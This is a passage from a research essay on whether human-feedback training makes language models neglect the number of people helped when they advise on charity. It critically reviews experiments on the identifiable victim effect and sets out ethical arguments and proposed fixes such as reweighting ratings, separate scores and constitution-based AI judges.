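The models also rated their own distress and empathy, and their distress ratings predicted their donations better than their empathy ratings did. This resembles what Kogut and Ritov found in students. However, the required format put the donation before the ratings, so a model could have produced ratings to match the amount it had just written.

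When Raiyan added details about one child step by step, the child's age raised donations more than her name did. Giving her age as seven raised the average gift by 38 cents, while adding that she was a girl named Rokia from Bamako lowered it to $3.27. A full story, with her two small braids and the younger brother she played with, brought it back up to $3.62. This last increase fits a taste for vivid writing better than a response to identification. But mentioning only that the child was seven had drawn about as much as the story, so vividness cannot be the whole explanation either.

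The largest gaps appeared in an experiment on cultural distance. Models gave $4.08 to Emily, a sick girl in the United States, and $3.80 to Rokia in Mali, but less than $2.90 when shown statistics about children in either country. The wording may explain much of this difference, because the prompt asked for help with "the medical treatment described below" and only the stories mentioned anyone receiving treatment. The preference for nearer children came largely from one model, GPT-OSS-20B.

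*Does Chat-GPT display scope insensitivity?*, an older, informal test posted on the forum LessWrong, varied the size of a problem more directly. It asked GPT-3.5 what share of its revenue a company should spend on a problem that made each affected employee lose a day of work a week. The answer stopped rising once the problem affected more than a quarter of the staff, and it hardly changed if affected employees couldn't work at all. But the neglect disappeared when the writer asked about every size of problem in one conversation, starting with the smallest. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the test is mainly of historical interest.

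### When a model sees both causes

People who compare one victim with a group usually favour the group. Raiyan's fourth experiment tested whether models do the same. Some trials showed the model only Rokia's appeal, some only the statistics, and some both. When it saw both, the model could divide its $5 between Rokia and a general fund for the millions affected, or keep some of it.

| What the model saw | To Rokia | To the statistical victims | Kept |
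|---|---|---|---|
| One appeal | $2.94 | $2.78 | – |
| Both appeals | $2.47 | $1.28 | $1.31 |

Raiyan concludes that comparison weakens the identifiable victim effect, because the average for trials with both appeals, $2.85, lies between the averages for each appeal alone. But this average doesn't show how the models divided the money between the two causes. When they saw both appeals, Rokia's lead grew from 16 cents to $1.19, and she received about two-thirds of what they gave.

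The figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports a result of $2.85 for these trials, but according to its description of the method, the result should be the amount that went to Rokia, which was $2.47. The three parts of the split add up to $5.06 instead of $5. Raiyan attributes the extra six cents to rounding, but rounding could account for no more than about two.

If the split is roughly right, comparing the two options had the opposite effect on these models from the one it has on people. The prompt may have contributed to the difference by listing Rokia first and calling the alternative a "general fund". It also gave no reason to think a dollar would help more people through the fund.

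This result bears on whether human feedback is the cause, because raters usually compare answers side by side. If they chose between the two causes as people do in experiments, most would pick the group, and a model that copied them would too. The models therefore probably did not learn their preference for Rokia directly from such choices. The preference could still come from raters' general liking for warm answers, or from fundraising letters in the pretraining text.

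### Does the later training strengthen the effect?

Raiyan argues that RLHF amplifies the identifiable victim effect. The main support is a comparison between two versions of Meta's LLaMA 3 70B. The effect was 0.47 in the base version, which had only pretraining, and 1.38 in the instruct version, which also had the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

However, most of this difference arises because d depends on the spread of the answers, and the instruct version's answers varied much less. It gave the named child exactly $5 every time. The instruct version gave the child 99 cents more than it gave in response to the statistics, and the base version gave 86 cents more. In percentage terms, the instruct version favoured the child less, giving 25% more compared with the base version's 38%.

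The later training therefore made the model more generous and more consistent, but barely widened the gap in dollars. The $5 limit may have hidden a stronger preference, since the instruct version could not give the child any more. But the base version already favoured the child before anyone had rated its answers, which suggests part of the effect comes from pretraining.

A second comparison, between the base and instruct versions of LLaMA 3 8B, is inconclusive. The instruct version gave $5 whatever it read, and the base version often failed to answer in the required format, leaving too few usable answers.

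Raiyan also compares two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The larger had an effect of 1.55 and the smaller −0.19, which Raiyan takes as a sign that the training shaped the larger model more deeply. But this comparison varies model size, not whether the model received human feedback. The result also depends on temperature, since the larger model slightly favoured the statistical victims at temperature 0. Raiyan's remaining argument, that step-by-step reasoning strengthens the effect in some models and reverses it in others, also relies on comparisons between models that differ in many ways.

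Even a clean difference between a base and an instruct model would not show that ratings were the cause, because instruct models also learn from example answers. Warm and generous examples could teach a model to give $5 to a hungry child without any rater choosing between two answers. Raiyan acknowledges that the two versions may differ in their data and training goals, and calls the comparison only "suggestive".

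### Why do some models lean the other way?

GPT-5.2 gave 68 cents more in response to the statistics than to the named child, and Claude Opus 4.6 favoured neither by much. OpenAI and Anthropic have both trained models on human ratings since at least 2022. If ratings always strengthened the preference for a single victim, we would expect these models to show it clearly. Either the ratings did not favour the single victim, or something else in the training outweighed them. The calculations about Rosa showed that a small reward for helping more people can reverse the effect of a preference for vividness.

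Training in reasoning is one possible reason that models differ. DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason at length before answering, favoured the statistical victims, while DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained with that focus, favoured the child. Other studies have found that some advanced models give a lot of weight to outcomes. For example, *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* compared two versions of ChatGPT and found that the more capable one gave more utilitarian answers, favouring the best overall result.

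*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared models with people on 20 moral scenarios and described many larger commercial models as "hyper-utilitarian". One scenario concerned banning a controversial user from a social media platform. When the researchers added that a ban would prevent harm, people became moderately more willing to support it, but some models reversed their answer completely.

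But more capable models are not consistently less biased. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, both released in 2026, strongly favoured the named child. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested whether irrelevant context sways models' choices between products. The two largest of four Qwen 3 models were less easily swayed than the two smaller ones, but the largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as easily swayed as the smallest. Letting the Qwen models reason before answering did not consistently make them less easily swayed.

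Newer models may still favour victims in other ways. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested whether models rate someone as a better person because they have been wronged. On a nine-point scale of moral character, being a victim raised a person's rating by 0.5 points with DeepSeek V3.1, about the same increase as in people. The increase was 1.4 points with ChatGPT 5 in its reasoning mode and 1.9 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

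A preference for statistical victims doesn't prove that a model takes numbers into account. GPT-5.2 might favour any appeal about a whole region and give the same amount whether it mentioned 3,000 children or three million. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* has a similar limitation. It asked models whom a driverless car should spare and estimated nine preferences, including one simply for saving more lives over fewer.

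Raiyan tested models that were available by April 2026. There appears to be no published repeat of these experiments on models released since then.

### A closer look at fine-tuning

The best evidence that later training can create a moral bias comes from a study of omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would lead to a better result, rather than of favouring a single victim. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 285 Americans and four models 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to legalise medically assisted suicide, and nine problems in which self-interest conflicted with the good of a group.

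The models recommended inaction in the moral dilemmas more often than people did. In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. Most models tended to answer "no" with either wording, so rewording a question could reverse their advice. People did not show this preference. Both biases also appeared in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

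Dolan's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (2025) reports that the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Later training | Strong omission and yes–no biases? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | None | No |
| Chatbot | General training as an assistant | Yes |
| Centaur | Data from psychology experiments | No |

This is stronger evidence than Raiyan's pair of LLaMA 3 models, because the pretrained version didn't show the biases at all. Centaur shows that further training doesn't always produce these biases, even when the training data records what people chose in experiments.

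People did not show the yes–no bias in their own answers, so raters probably did not pass it on from their own habits. They may instead have preferred cautious answers from a chatbot, and so trained the model to say "no". A model could learn to overlook numbers in a similarly indirect way, even if its raters would have noticed them.

Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training the model on what "the company and its users considered good behavior". Maier also argued that asking people how much they like a model's answers is not enough to detect or prevent such biases. But the chatbot version of Llama was trained on example answers as well as ratings, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two caused the biases. A model biased towards inaction may also still respond to how many people an action would help.

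*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak et al., 2024) provides earlier evidence of the same kind. It compared models with and without training to follow instructions, and the models with that training showed more of three other biases, including a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Many of those models are now obsolete, and this comparison didn't isolate the effect of human ratings either.

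### What example answers can do without raters

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, came closer to separating the effects of example answers from those of ratings. They began with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had gone through midtraining, an extra stage after pretraining, on 3,000 texts about compassion for animals. They then trained two copies of it on example answers and two by reinforcement learning from a reward model. In each pair, one copy was trained on general questions and the other on programming tasks.

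Before this training, the model scored 60.2% on 30 English questions about the treatment of animals. The table gives each copy's score afterwards.

| Material | Trained on example answers | Trained with a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 35.7% | 15.4% |
| Programming tasks | 65.2% | 30.3% |

Training on example answers to general questions, without any preference pairs or reward model, lowered the score by nearly 25 points. A value that a model learned earlier can therefore fade even if no rater compares its answers. Scores fell further in the copies trained with reward models based on human preferences. Seawell and colleagues suggest that such reward models leave out animal welfare and may penalise answers that mention it unprompted.

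The experiment can't confirm that suggestion. The two copies trained by reinforcement learning used different reward models, so the effect of the material can't be separated from that of the reward model. The drop may also reflect general damage to a small model. After training on example answers to general questions, the model scored 22% on control questions, down from 56%, and two of the 20 answers the researchers checked were partly garbled.

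Training for helpfulness does not always lower scores either. In *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used direct preference optimisation to train AI agents first to avoid harmful actions and then to be more helpful. The effects of the safety training largely survived.

Seawell and colleagues also used MORU, a test of moral reasoning that includes a score for scope sensitivity. One question is whether killing 10,000 microbes on Jupiter's moon Europa matters less because billions more live there. The copy trained on general example answers gave a nonsensical reply and scored zero. The copy trained on programming examples received full marks for weighing the worth of each organism against the size of the population. A model can therefore score highly by discussing scale, even if its choices would not change with the number affected.

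Few questions in *MORU* are mainly about scale, including only two of the 34 Europa questions, according to the Inspect Evals documentation. In *MORU*'s announced results, GPT-5.2 had the highest overall score of ten models, at 84.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest, at 67.6%. These totals combine scope sensitivity with many other qualities, so they don't show which model's answers are more sensitive to numbers.

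### Testing one model at every stage

A better experiment would test the same model after pretraining, after fine-tuning on example answers and after training on human ratings. *Constitutional midtraining* similarly tested models with 120 billion parameters at three points in their training to study how well values last.

The test could use the choice between Rosa's operation and the programme against eye infections, with the programme saving the sight of either two or 2,000 children. The researcher would measure the probability the model assigns to each recommendation. This works even for a pretrained model that can't follow a required format, and it avoids the problem of models that always give $5. If the pretrained model assigns a 50% probability to recommending the programme when it would save the sight of two children, and 80% when it would save the sight of 2,000, its response to the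 number is 30 percentage points.

The table gives invented results for three possible causes of a weak response in the finished model.

| Source of the neglect | After pretraining | After example answers | After human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| Example answers | 30 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| Training on ratings | 30 points | 30 points | 5 points |

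In practice, each stage could remove part of the response. The researcher would also have to check that any fall wasn't caused by the model recommending the programme nearly every time.

A fall at the last stage might not be due to the raters' choices, because reinforcement learning can change a model in other ways. To find out, the researcher could make three copies of the model after fine-tuning on example answers and train each with the same method and penalty λ. The first copy would learn from all the human ratings, the second from all except those for questions about aid, and the third from the same pairs of answers as the first, but with the preferred answer in each pair picked at random.

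If only the first copy stopped responding to the number of children, the likely cause would be direct bias in the ratings on questions about aid. If the second copy also stopped, the likely cause would be carry-over from ratings on other questions. If all three did, the neglect would probably come from the training procedure rather than the raters' preferences.

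## Which of these preferences are mistakes, and can the ratings be corrected?

A developer who corrects ratings has to decide which of them are wrong. This is easy when a rater prefers an answer with an arithmetic error, but harder when a rater would rather pay for one named child's eye operation than save the sight of 20 other children, because philosophers disagree about when it is wrong to favour one known person.

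### The case for calling it an error

Philosophers would call Rosa an identified life and the 20 children statistical lives, because nobody can say which 20 of the 1,000 in the programme would otherwise go blind. In *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015) write that our stronger inclination to help identified people leads us to put treatment before prevention. After a mine collapsed in Chile in August 2010, for example, the government spent $10 million to $20 million rescuing 33 trapped miners. That is at least $300,000 each, and safety measures in the mines would have been more cost-effective.

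The simplest argument against this inclination is that every life has equal worth. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler applied it to HIV in 2009. Drugs for people who already have AIDS save identified lives, while prevention may save more lives for the same money, though nobody will ever know whose. Brock and Wikler saw no sound moral basis for giving the identified patients any priority. In *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*, Frick examines their claim critically and argues that even early treatment that makes patients less likely to infect others does not remove the choice between treatment and prevention.

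Another argument that some of these preferences are mistakes is that they change when nothing important about the victims has changed. In Kogut and Ritov's research, students gave more to one child than to a group when each student saw only one appeal, but more to the group when they had to choose between the two. It is hard to see how both patterns could reflect what the students thought the children's lives were worth.

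Economic valuations can shift in a similar way. Suppose 1,000 workers each face a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, and each would pay $5,000 to remove it, or $5 million in total. If we then learn one worker faces certain death and the others face no risk, the total becomes whatever that one worker can pay, although we still expect one death. *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2007) finds that such information changes the economic value of reducing a risk but not social welfare, defined as the sum of everyone's expected utility.

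The psychologist Paul Bloom blames empathy, which he compares in *Against Empathy* (2016) to a spotlight that picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. He argues that empathy is insensitive to numbers, and would rather we helped people out of a more detached compassion guided by reasoning. The philosopher Michael Slote, who bases morality on empathy, wrote the chapter "Why not empathy?" in *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*.

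### Reasons to favour one person

The clearest exception is when the user has a special tie to the person in need. If Rosa's father asks where to spend his $3,000, few people would tell him to let his daughter go blind to help 20 strangers. Because the tie that matters is the user's rather than the rater's, it is a reason to recommend the operation only if the user has mentioned it.

Concentrated risk is a more contested reason to favour Rosa. The programme has about a 2% chance of saving the sight of any given child among the 1,000 enrolled, whereas Rosa will almost certainly go blind without her operation. Some philosophers hold that we should be able to justify a choice to each person it affects, and should compare people's claims one at a time without adding them up. On that view, Rosa's claim is about 50 times as strong as any other child's.

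This argument would support choosing Rosa however large the programme was. If the programme treated 100,000 children and saved the sight of 2,000, each child's chance of benefiting would still be 2%. A rater who accepted the argument would therefore produce the same labels as one who never noticed the number of children. We could tell the two raters apart by changing each child's risk. If the programme treated only the 20 children who were certain to go blind without it, each would have as strong a claim as Rosa, and the argument would no longer support choosing her. Critics of the argument reply that those 20 children would each lose as much as Rosa in either case, and that their blindness doesn't matter less because we can't predict who they are.

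John Taurek went further in his 1977 article "Should the Numbers Count?". He imagined a drug that could save either one person who needed all of it or five people who each needed a fifth. He would toss a coin, because no one would suffer five deaths and the coin would give all six an equal chance. Raters who agreed with him would ignore the number of children, but they would choose Rosa's operation only half the time. Some of his critics prefer a weighted lottery, which would give Rosa one chance in 21.

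We might also favour Rosa because she is worse off than the other children. That could justify counting a benefit to her two or three times, although 20 children would still outweigh her. But knowing a person's name doesn't make them worse off. Macklin and Cowan (2012), in *Given Resource Constraints, It Would Be Unethical To Divert Antiretroviral Drugs*, argue against moving HIV drugs from treatment to prevention while drugs are scarce. The patients who would lose their drugs are already ill, which is a reason to treat them first whether or not anyone knows who they are.

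Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, notes that people give more to identified victims and also think they have stronger obligations to them. As his title suggests, a rater who favours an identified victim such as Rosa may be taking a side in a serious dispute.

However, none of these reasons depends on how an answer describes Rosa. Mentioning that she holds her picture book an inch from her nose doesn't make her worse off or change anyone's risk. Raters who switched from the programme to the operation because the answers were vivid could not defend the switch by appealing to concentrated risk or to Taurek.

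A user may still need vivid or warm writing. Someone who has just lost a brother to malaria and wants to give money in his memory may want comfort as well as advice. A rater who prefers the comforting answer isn't making a mistake, but the user's grief is not a reason to recommend a malaria charity that saves fewer lives than another charity would.

| The user's situation | What it means for the tone | What it means for the recommendation |
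|---|---|---|
| Has $3,000 to give and mentions no ties | Mostly a matter of taste | The number of people helped is a strong reason |
| Is the father of a girl who needs an operation | Calls for warmth | Favours the operation |
| Wants to give in memory of a brother who died of malaria | Calls for comfort | Favours malaria charities, but not a less effective one |

A single label cannot record both judgments.

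### Lowering the weight of suspect labels

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose a way to stop biased labels from dominating a reward model. Their method adjusts β, which measures how closely raters' choices follow the scores. Developers normally use one value of β for every label, but Horter and colleagues give each label its own:

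1. An AI judge reads the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice. It estimates D, the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias.
2. A formula converts D into a β between 0 and 1, with a lower β for more suspect labels.
3. The developer trains the reward model on all the labels, using these values of β.
4. The language model then learns from the reward model in the usual way.

The formula is:

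β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k controls how sharply β falls around that point. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a label with a D of 0.3 has a β of 0.95, and a label with a D of 0.5 has a β of 0.05.

When β is close to zero, the preference formula treats the rater's choice as almost random, so the reward model learns almost nothing from it. Suppose that 60 raters choose the moving answer that recommends Rosa's operation and 40 choose the plain answer that recommends the programme. With β at 1 for every label, the answer about Rosa scores 0.4 points higher. If the judge puts D at 0.5 for the 60 labels and 0.3 for the other 40, then at the start of training the 60 carry about as much weight as three ordinary labels and the 40 about as much as 38, so the answer recommending the programme gets the higher score.

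Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions about well-known biases, such as the conjunction fallacy. Psychologists illustrate this fallacy with Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

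For each question, the researchers paired the sound answer with a biased one and assigned the labels themselves instead of using human raters. In the main experiment, they marked the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the sound one. They then trained Mistral 7B, a small language model, and measured how often it chose the sound answer to 2,900 new questions.

| Biased labels for each sound label | Sound answers after ordinary training | Sound answers with adjusted β |
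|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the model chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time. When biased labels outnumbered sound ones three to one, ordinary training nearly eliminated sound answers, while the adjusted method raised their share by 25 points. The result is still modest, since choosing at random between the two answers to each question would be right half the time.

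The collapse to 1.8% also clearly shows amplification. When 75% of labels favour the biased answer, the preference formula gives it a lead of about 1.1 points. Because the penalty λ was only 0.04, training should make the model choose that answer almost every time, which is what happened.

Neither using the same lower β for every label nor assigning β at random prevented the collapse. The judge also had to consider which answer the rater chose. In a smaller experiment, Horter and colleagues lowered β whenever a question seemed likely to provoke a bias, whatever the rater had chosen. The model then gave sound answers only 9% of the time, compared with 55% when β depended on the chosen answer. When a rater avoids the trap in the Linda problem, for example, lowering β for the whole question discounts that useful label along with the mistaken ones.

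The gains depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases it detected with over 85% accuracy, the share of sound answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than after ordinary training. For the four it detected with under 55% accuracy, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also corrected the judge, using 20 answered examples of each bias to find where its scores pointed the wrong way and reversing them there.

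When three-quarters of the labels are biased, a method that recovers the other quarter relies mostly on the judge's opinion. This makes it similar to feedback from an AI judge that applies written principles, although the raters' labels still limit what the reward model can learn.

### Would the method work for scope neglect?

Horter and colleagues mention scope insensitivity as a bias that could distort ratings, but they did not test it. They took their larger set of questions from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), which covers 30 biases chosen mainly by how often they appear in management publications. The list includes neither scope neglect nor the identifiable victim effect. The smaller set covers eight biases. The closest to scope neglect is insensitivity to sample size, which people show when they trust a result from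 ten patients as much as one from 1,000. That bias concerns how reliable a number is rather than how much it matters.

Adding scope neglect would require a different kind of test. Malberg and colleagues usually compare a model's answers to two versions of a question. In their anchoring test, a manager decides what share of a resource to spend on some purpose, and one version first asks whether the share will be above a figure such as 87%. A biased model changes its answer when it sees that figure. Scope neglect is the mistake of keeping the same answer when the number of victims changes, so a test would have to specify how much the answer *should* change, which Taurek and his critics dispute.

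An AI judge would also struggle to recognise scope neglect from one label. A rater who chooses Rosa's operation over a programme that would save the sight of 20 children might choose the programme if it would save the sight of 200. The judge would need a set of labels with different numbers to tell whether the number affects the rater's choice. The judge may also have the same bias. When Raiyan's models saw both appeals, they gave Rokia about two-thirds of what they donated, and a judge that shared their preference might treat the labels favouring the programme as suspect.

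Even a perfect judge would not stop the model from applying preferences learned on ordinary questions to questions about aid. A rater who prefers a warm answer about grief has shown no bias, so the judge would rightly leave that label at full weight. The experiments also only asked the model to choose A or B, so the results don't show how it would learn from longer answers that differ in tone.

### Filtering and training the raters

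Developers could instead discard ratings that do not reflect a real opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types: those given without an opinion, opinions formed on the spot, errors such as misreading the task, and genuine preferences. They examined 44 cases where a rater gave clearly different scores to the same exchange, and judged that in 25 of them the rater had no opinion to report. They would discard or discount such ratings, but keep genuine preferences even when raters disagree.

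They also looked at what happens when a developer keeps only consistent raters, using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were from 0 to 100. They measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of the same person's scores. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half.

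Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five raters and report that filtering out the inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. In an appendix, they report that verdicts changed on 17 requests when the panels contained only the more consistent raters, and on 11 when they contained only the less consistent ones. If the 18.6% combines these two counts, keeping the more consistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts. The researchers did not test whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be better.

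Filtering out raters whose scores vary more within a theme could make scope neglect worse. Suppose one rater scores charity advice higher when it would help more children, and another ignores the number. The first rater's scores will vary more, so the filter could remove that rater and keep the other. Asking raters the same question twice would avoid this problem and catch people who answer at random, but someone who ignored the number both times would pass.

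A developer could also try to change how raters judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues asked people to compare short routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple game. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. People could judge a route by the points scored along it or by the quality of the decisions it reflected. The researchers tried several ways to get people to use one standard or the other.

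| Method | People per group | Did choices move towards the intended standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant figure for each route | 39–43 | Yes, for both standards |
| Teach people to calculate the figure | 10 | Yes, for both standards |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Yes for points, no for decisions |
| Reword the question | 9 | Slightly, and reliably only for points |

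To ask about points, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" In a version of the game that involved chance, one new wording reliably moved people towards a standard the researchers had not intended. They suspect that tiredness explains the failure in the second game, because people had to learn a difficult calculation and then a new set of rules. Raters who move between questions about medicine, law and charity might have a similar problem.

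Showing the relevant figure may suit charity advice better than it suited the game, where it required knowing the correct scores in advance. Developers normally don't know them. But charity researchers often estimate how many people a programme helps, so a rating tool could display "1 child" beside one answer and "20 children" beside the other. The figures would still need context, since people respond more to a number when they know the range it comes from.

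These were small studies of a game with fixed rules, not of chatbot answers. They show that people can learn to apply a standard, but the same training could teach them a bad one. A short lesson about the identifiable victim effect might only reduce sympathy for Rosa, just as Small and colleagues' lesson only reduced sympathy for the hungry girl.

### Separate scores for tone and substance

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the choice of raters should depend on what their ratings are for. Raters may be applying the developer's preferences to cases the developer has no time to judge. They may be giving evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or, if they represent the public, they may have some authority to decide how the model should behave.

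An answer about Rosa raises questions of all these kinds. Whether its tone should be warm or neutral is largely a matter of style, which Coyne would leave to the developer's preferences, perhaps with evidence of what users like. Whether the programme would really save the sight of 20 children is a factual question, so the raters should have relevant knowledge, as specialists in eye disease would. But that expertise doesn't tell them whether 20 children should outweigh one. Coyne thinks either the developer or a representative group may decide where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter.

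Coyne therefore recommends collecting a separate rating for each quality, with raters and instructions suited to it. In the earlier example, the reward model gave 0.8 points for vivid writing and 0.4 for recommending the programme, so the vivid answer about Rosa scored higher than the plain answer that recommended the programme. Separate scores would show the developer that the winning answer had the weaker recommendation. The developer could then triple the weight on the recommendation, so that the plain answer would win by 1.2 to 0.8. A vivid answer that recommended the programme would score highest, at 2.0.

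Asking one rater to score writing and substance separately might not be enough, because liking the writing could affect the score for substance. Participants in PRISM, for instance, found longer answers more factual. A developer could avoid this by using two groups of raters. One group would compare only answers that make the same recommendation, which would isolate tone. The other would see only each recommendation and the number of children it would help.

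Separate scoring also addresses carry-over more directly than adjusting β does. Ratings of ordinary answers could train the tone model to give warm answers higher scores without affecting the score for the recommendation. However, the language model would still learn to favour vivid answers about Rosa if the developer gave tone too much weight.

Coyne cites earlier research in which separate ratings worked better than overall ones, but reports no new experiment. Using separate ratings also takes more computing, and somebody has to decide how much each score counts. Coyne points out that a single overall rating already contains an unstated weighting. Choosing the weights raises the same question about whose judgment should count.

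### Is it paternalistic to overrule raters?

When an AI judge discounts what a rater chose, the developer is in effect claiming to know the rater's preferences better than the rater does. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that this risks paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts may help people who must decide quickly, but that we should not pass them on unthinkingly to a model whose advice many users will accept with little question.

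The reply works well for the Linda problem but less well for Rosa. Most people who understand the explanation of the Linda problem would agree that they had made a mistake, so the corrected label matches their considered view. In Rosa's case, the larger experiments mostly failed to find a general preference for one identified victim, so the evidence that Horter and colleagues require is missing. Some people also still defend the choice after hearing the arguments against it.

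Leaving the ratings alone would not be neutral either, because developers already shape them. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, compare RLHF to a survey and point out that developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour, then filter out or merge their disagreements. OpenAI said it was aligning InstructGPT to its own researchers' preferences. Coyne argues that if raters are only applying a developer's preferences, the developer has no reason to keep a judgment it thinks is wrong.

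The objection is stronger when a company says its raters speak for the public. If that company discounted every label favouring Rosa, it would be deciding a moral question itself while crediting the public with the decision. Coyne warns that this can make the company appear less responsible for its model's behaviour than it is.

A developer could return a suspect label to the rater, with the figures for both options, and ask them to reconsider. If the rater sees that the same $3,000 would save the sight of 20 children and switches to the programme, the developer can use the new label without overruling anyone. If the rater still chooses Rosa, the label probably reflects a moral view, and a developer that discounts it should say it is doing so on moral grounds.

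## Can feedback based on written principles counteract the pull?

Before anyone judges an answer, a developer can write down how much the number of people helped should matter morally, and have an AI judge apply that principle. This feedback could teach a model to weigh how many people its advice would help. But the principle would have to mention numbers clearly, and the judge would have to follow it even when the rival answer was better written. Nobody appears to have trained a model on such a principle and then tested whether its advice responds to the number of people helped. The nearest evidence comes from prompts and from training on other moral questions.

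### How an AI judge takes over from raters

The best-known method is constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They started with a model that human ratings had made helpful, but that would also help with harmful requests. The method has six steps:

1. The model answers a prompt that tries to provoke something harmful.
2. A second prompt gives the model a principle, drawn at random from a short list, and asks it to criticise its answer.
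3. The model rewrites the answer to deal with the criticism. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat with other principles.
4. The researchers fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers.
5. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and an AI judge estimates how likely each is to be the better one under a principle.
6. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and use it for reinforcement learning.

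In the first version of constitutional AI, an AI judge decided which answer was less harmful, but human raters still decided which was more helpful, and the reward model learned from both. Someone who asks where to give $3,000 isn't trying to provoke anything harmful, so raters would have judged the answers. This version would therefore have done little about scope neglect in charity advice, however good the AI judge was.

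The judge's estimates could still be useful, though, because they are probabilities, whereas a rater only picks an answer. A judge could estimate a 60% chance that the programme is the better recommendation when it would save the sight of two children, and a 95% chance when it would save the sight of 2,000. With β at 1, the preference formula turns these estimates into leads of 0.4 and 2.9 points. The reward model could then learn how much the number of children matters, if the judge's estimates rise with it.

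### What the current documents cover

Anthropic has since replaced its list of separate principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. *Claude's new constitution*, the January 2026 announcement of the change, reports that Claude models use the document to write training data, including conversations, answers that fit the constitution and "rankings of possible responses". These rankings do the same job as the AI judge's labels in the original method. The announcement doesn't limit them to harmful requests or specify how they are balanced against human ratings.

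*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "how many people are affected" among the things that make a possible harm more serious, and says that harms across a whole society are generally worse than contained ones. The passage concerns harm that Claude might cause or assist, not a choice between two ways of helping. A judge could extend the idea to Rosa and the 20 children, but would have to do so without explicit guidance from the passage.

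The constitution lets Claude try to change people's minds by "appealing to emotions or self-interest in ways that are accurate and relevant", but it doesn't let Claude create a false impression, even through selective emphasis. The vivid answer recommending Rosa's operation would probably be allowed, since her picture book is relevant and the answer also gives the figure for the programme. An answer that left out the 20 children would be much closer to deception. These rules therefore discourage a misleading story about Rosa, but an accurate and moving one could still determine which option the answer recommends.

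Other passages could even support the operation. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat moral intuitions as evidence even when nobody can justify them systematically. They also want it to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, which presumably covers how they spend their money.

One of their suggestions favours the programme. Because many people send Claude similar messages, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices", so they recommend imagining 1,000 users who all send the same one. They mainly apply this to requests that might be dangerous, but it also suits charity advice. If 1,000 people each had $3,000 and followed the same recommendation, they would save the sight of 1,000 children by paying for operations, or 20,000 by funding programmes like the one in our example. The exercise makes this difference harder to overlook,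 and is also a reminder that a few of the 1,000 users might be fathers of girls like Rosa.

OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Under its 2025 versions, models should not steer users by psychologically manipulating them or concealing relevant facts. Like Anthropic's rules on honesty, this rule restricts how a model may argue for a charity more than which charity it may choose.

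*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI has also trained models to reason about written policies. The model first answers with the relevant policy in its prompt and reasons about how the policy applies. A judge model, also given the policy, selects the good examples. The developer then removes the policy from the prompts in those examples and trains the model on them, so that it learns to recall the policy unprompted. In a later stage of reinforcement learning, the judge scores new answers. OpenAI used the method for safety policies, such as when to refuse a request, and this part of the training needed no human labels. A developer could similarly use a policy on charity advice to train a model to compare numbers before it writes.

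### Applying a principle to the $3,000 question

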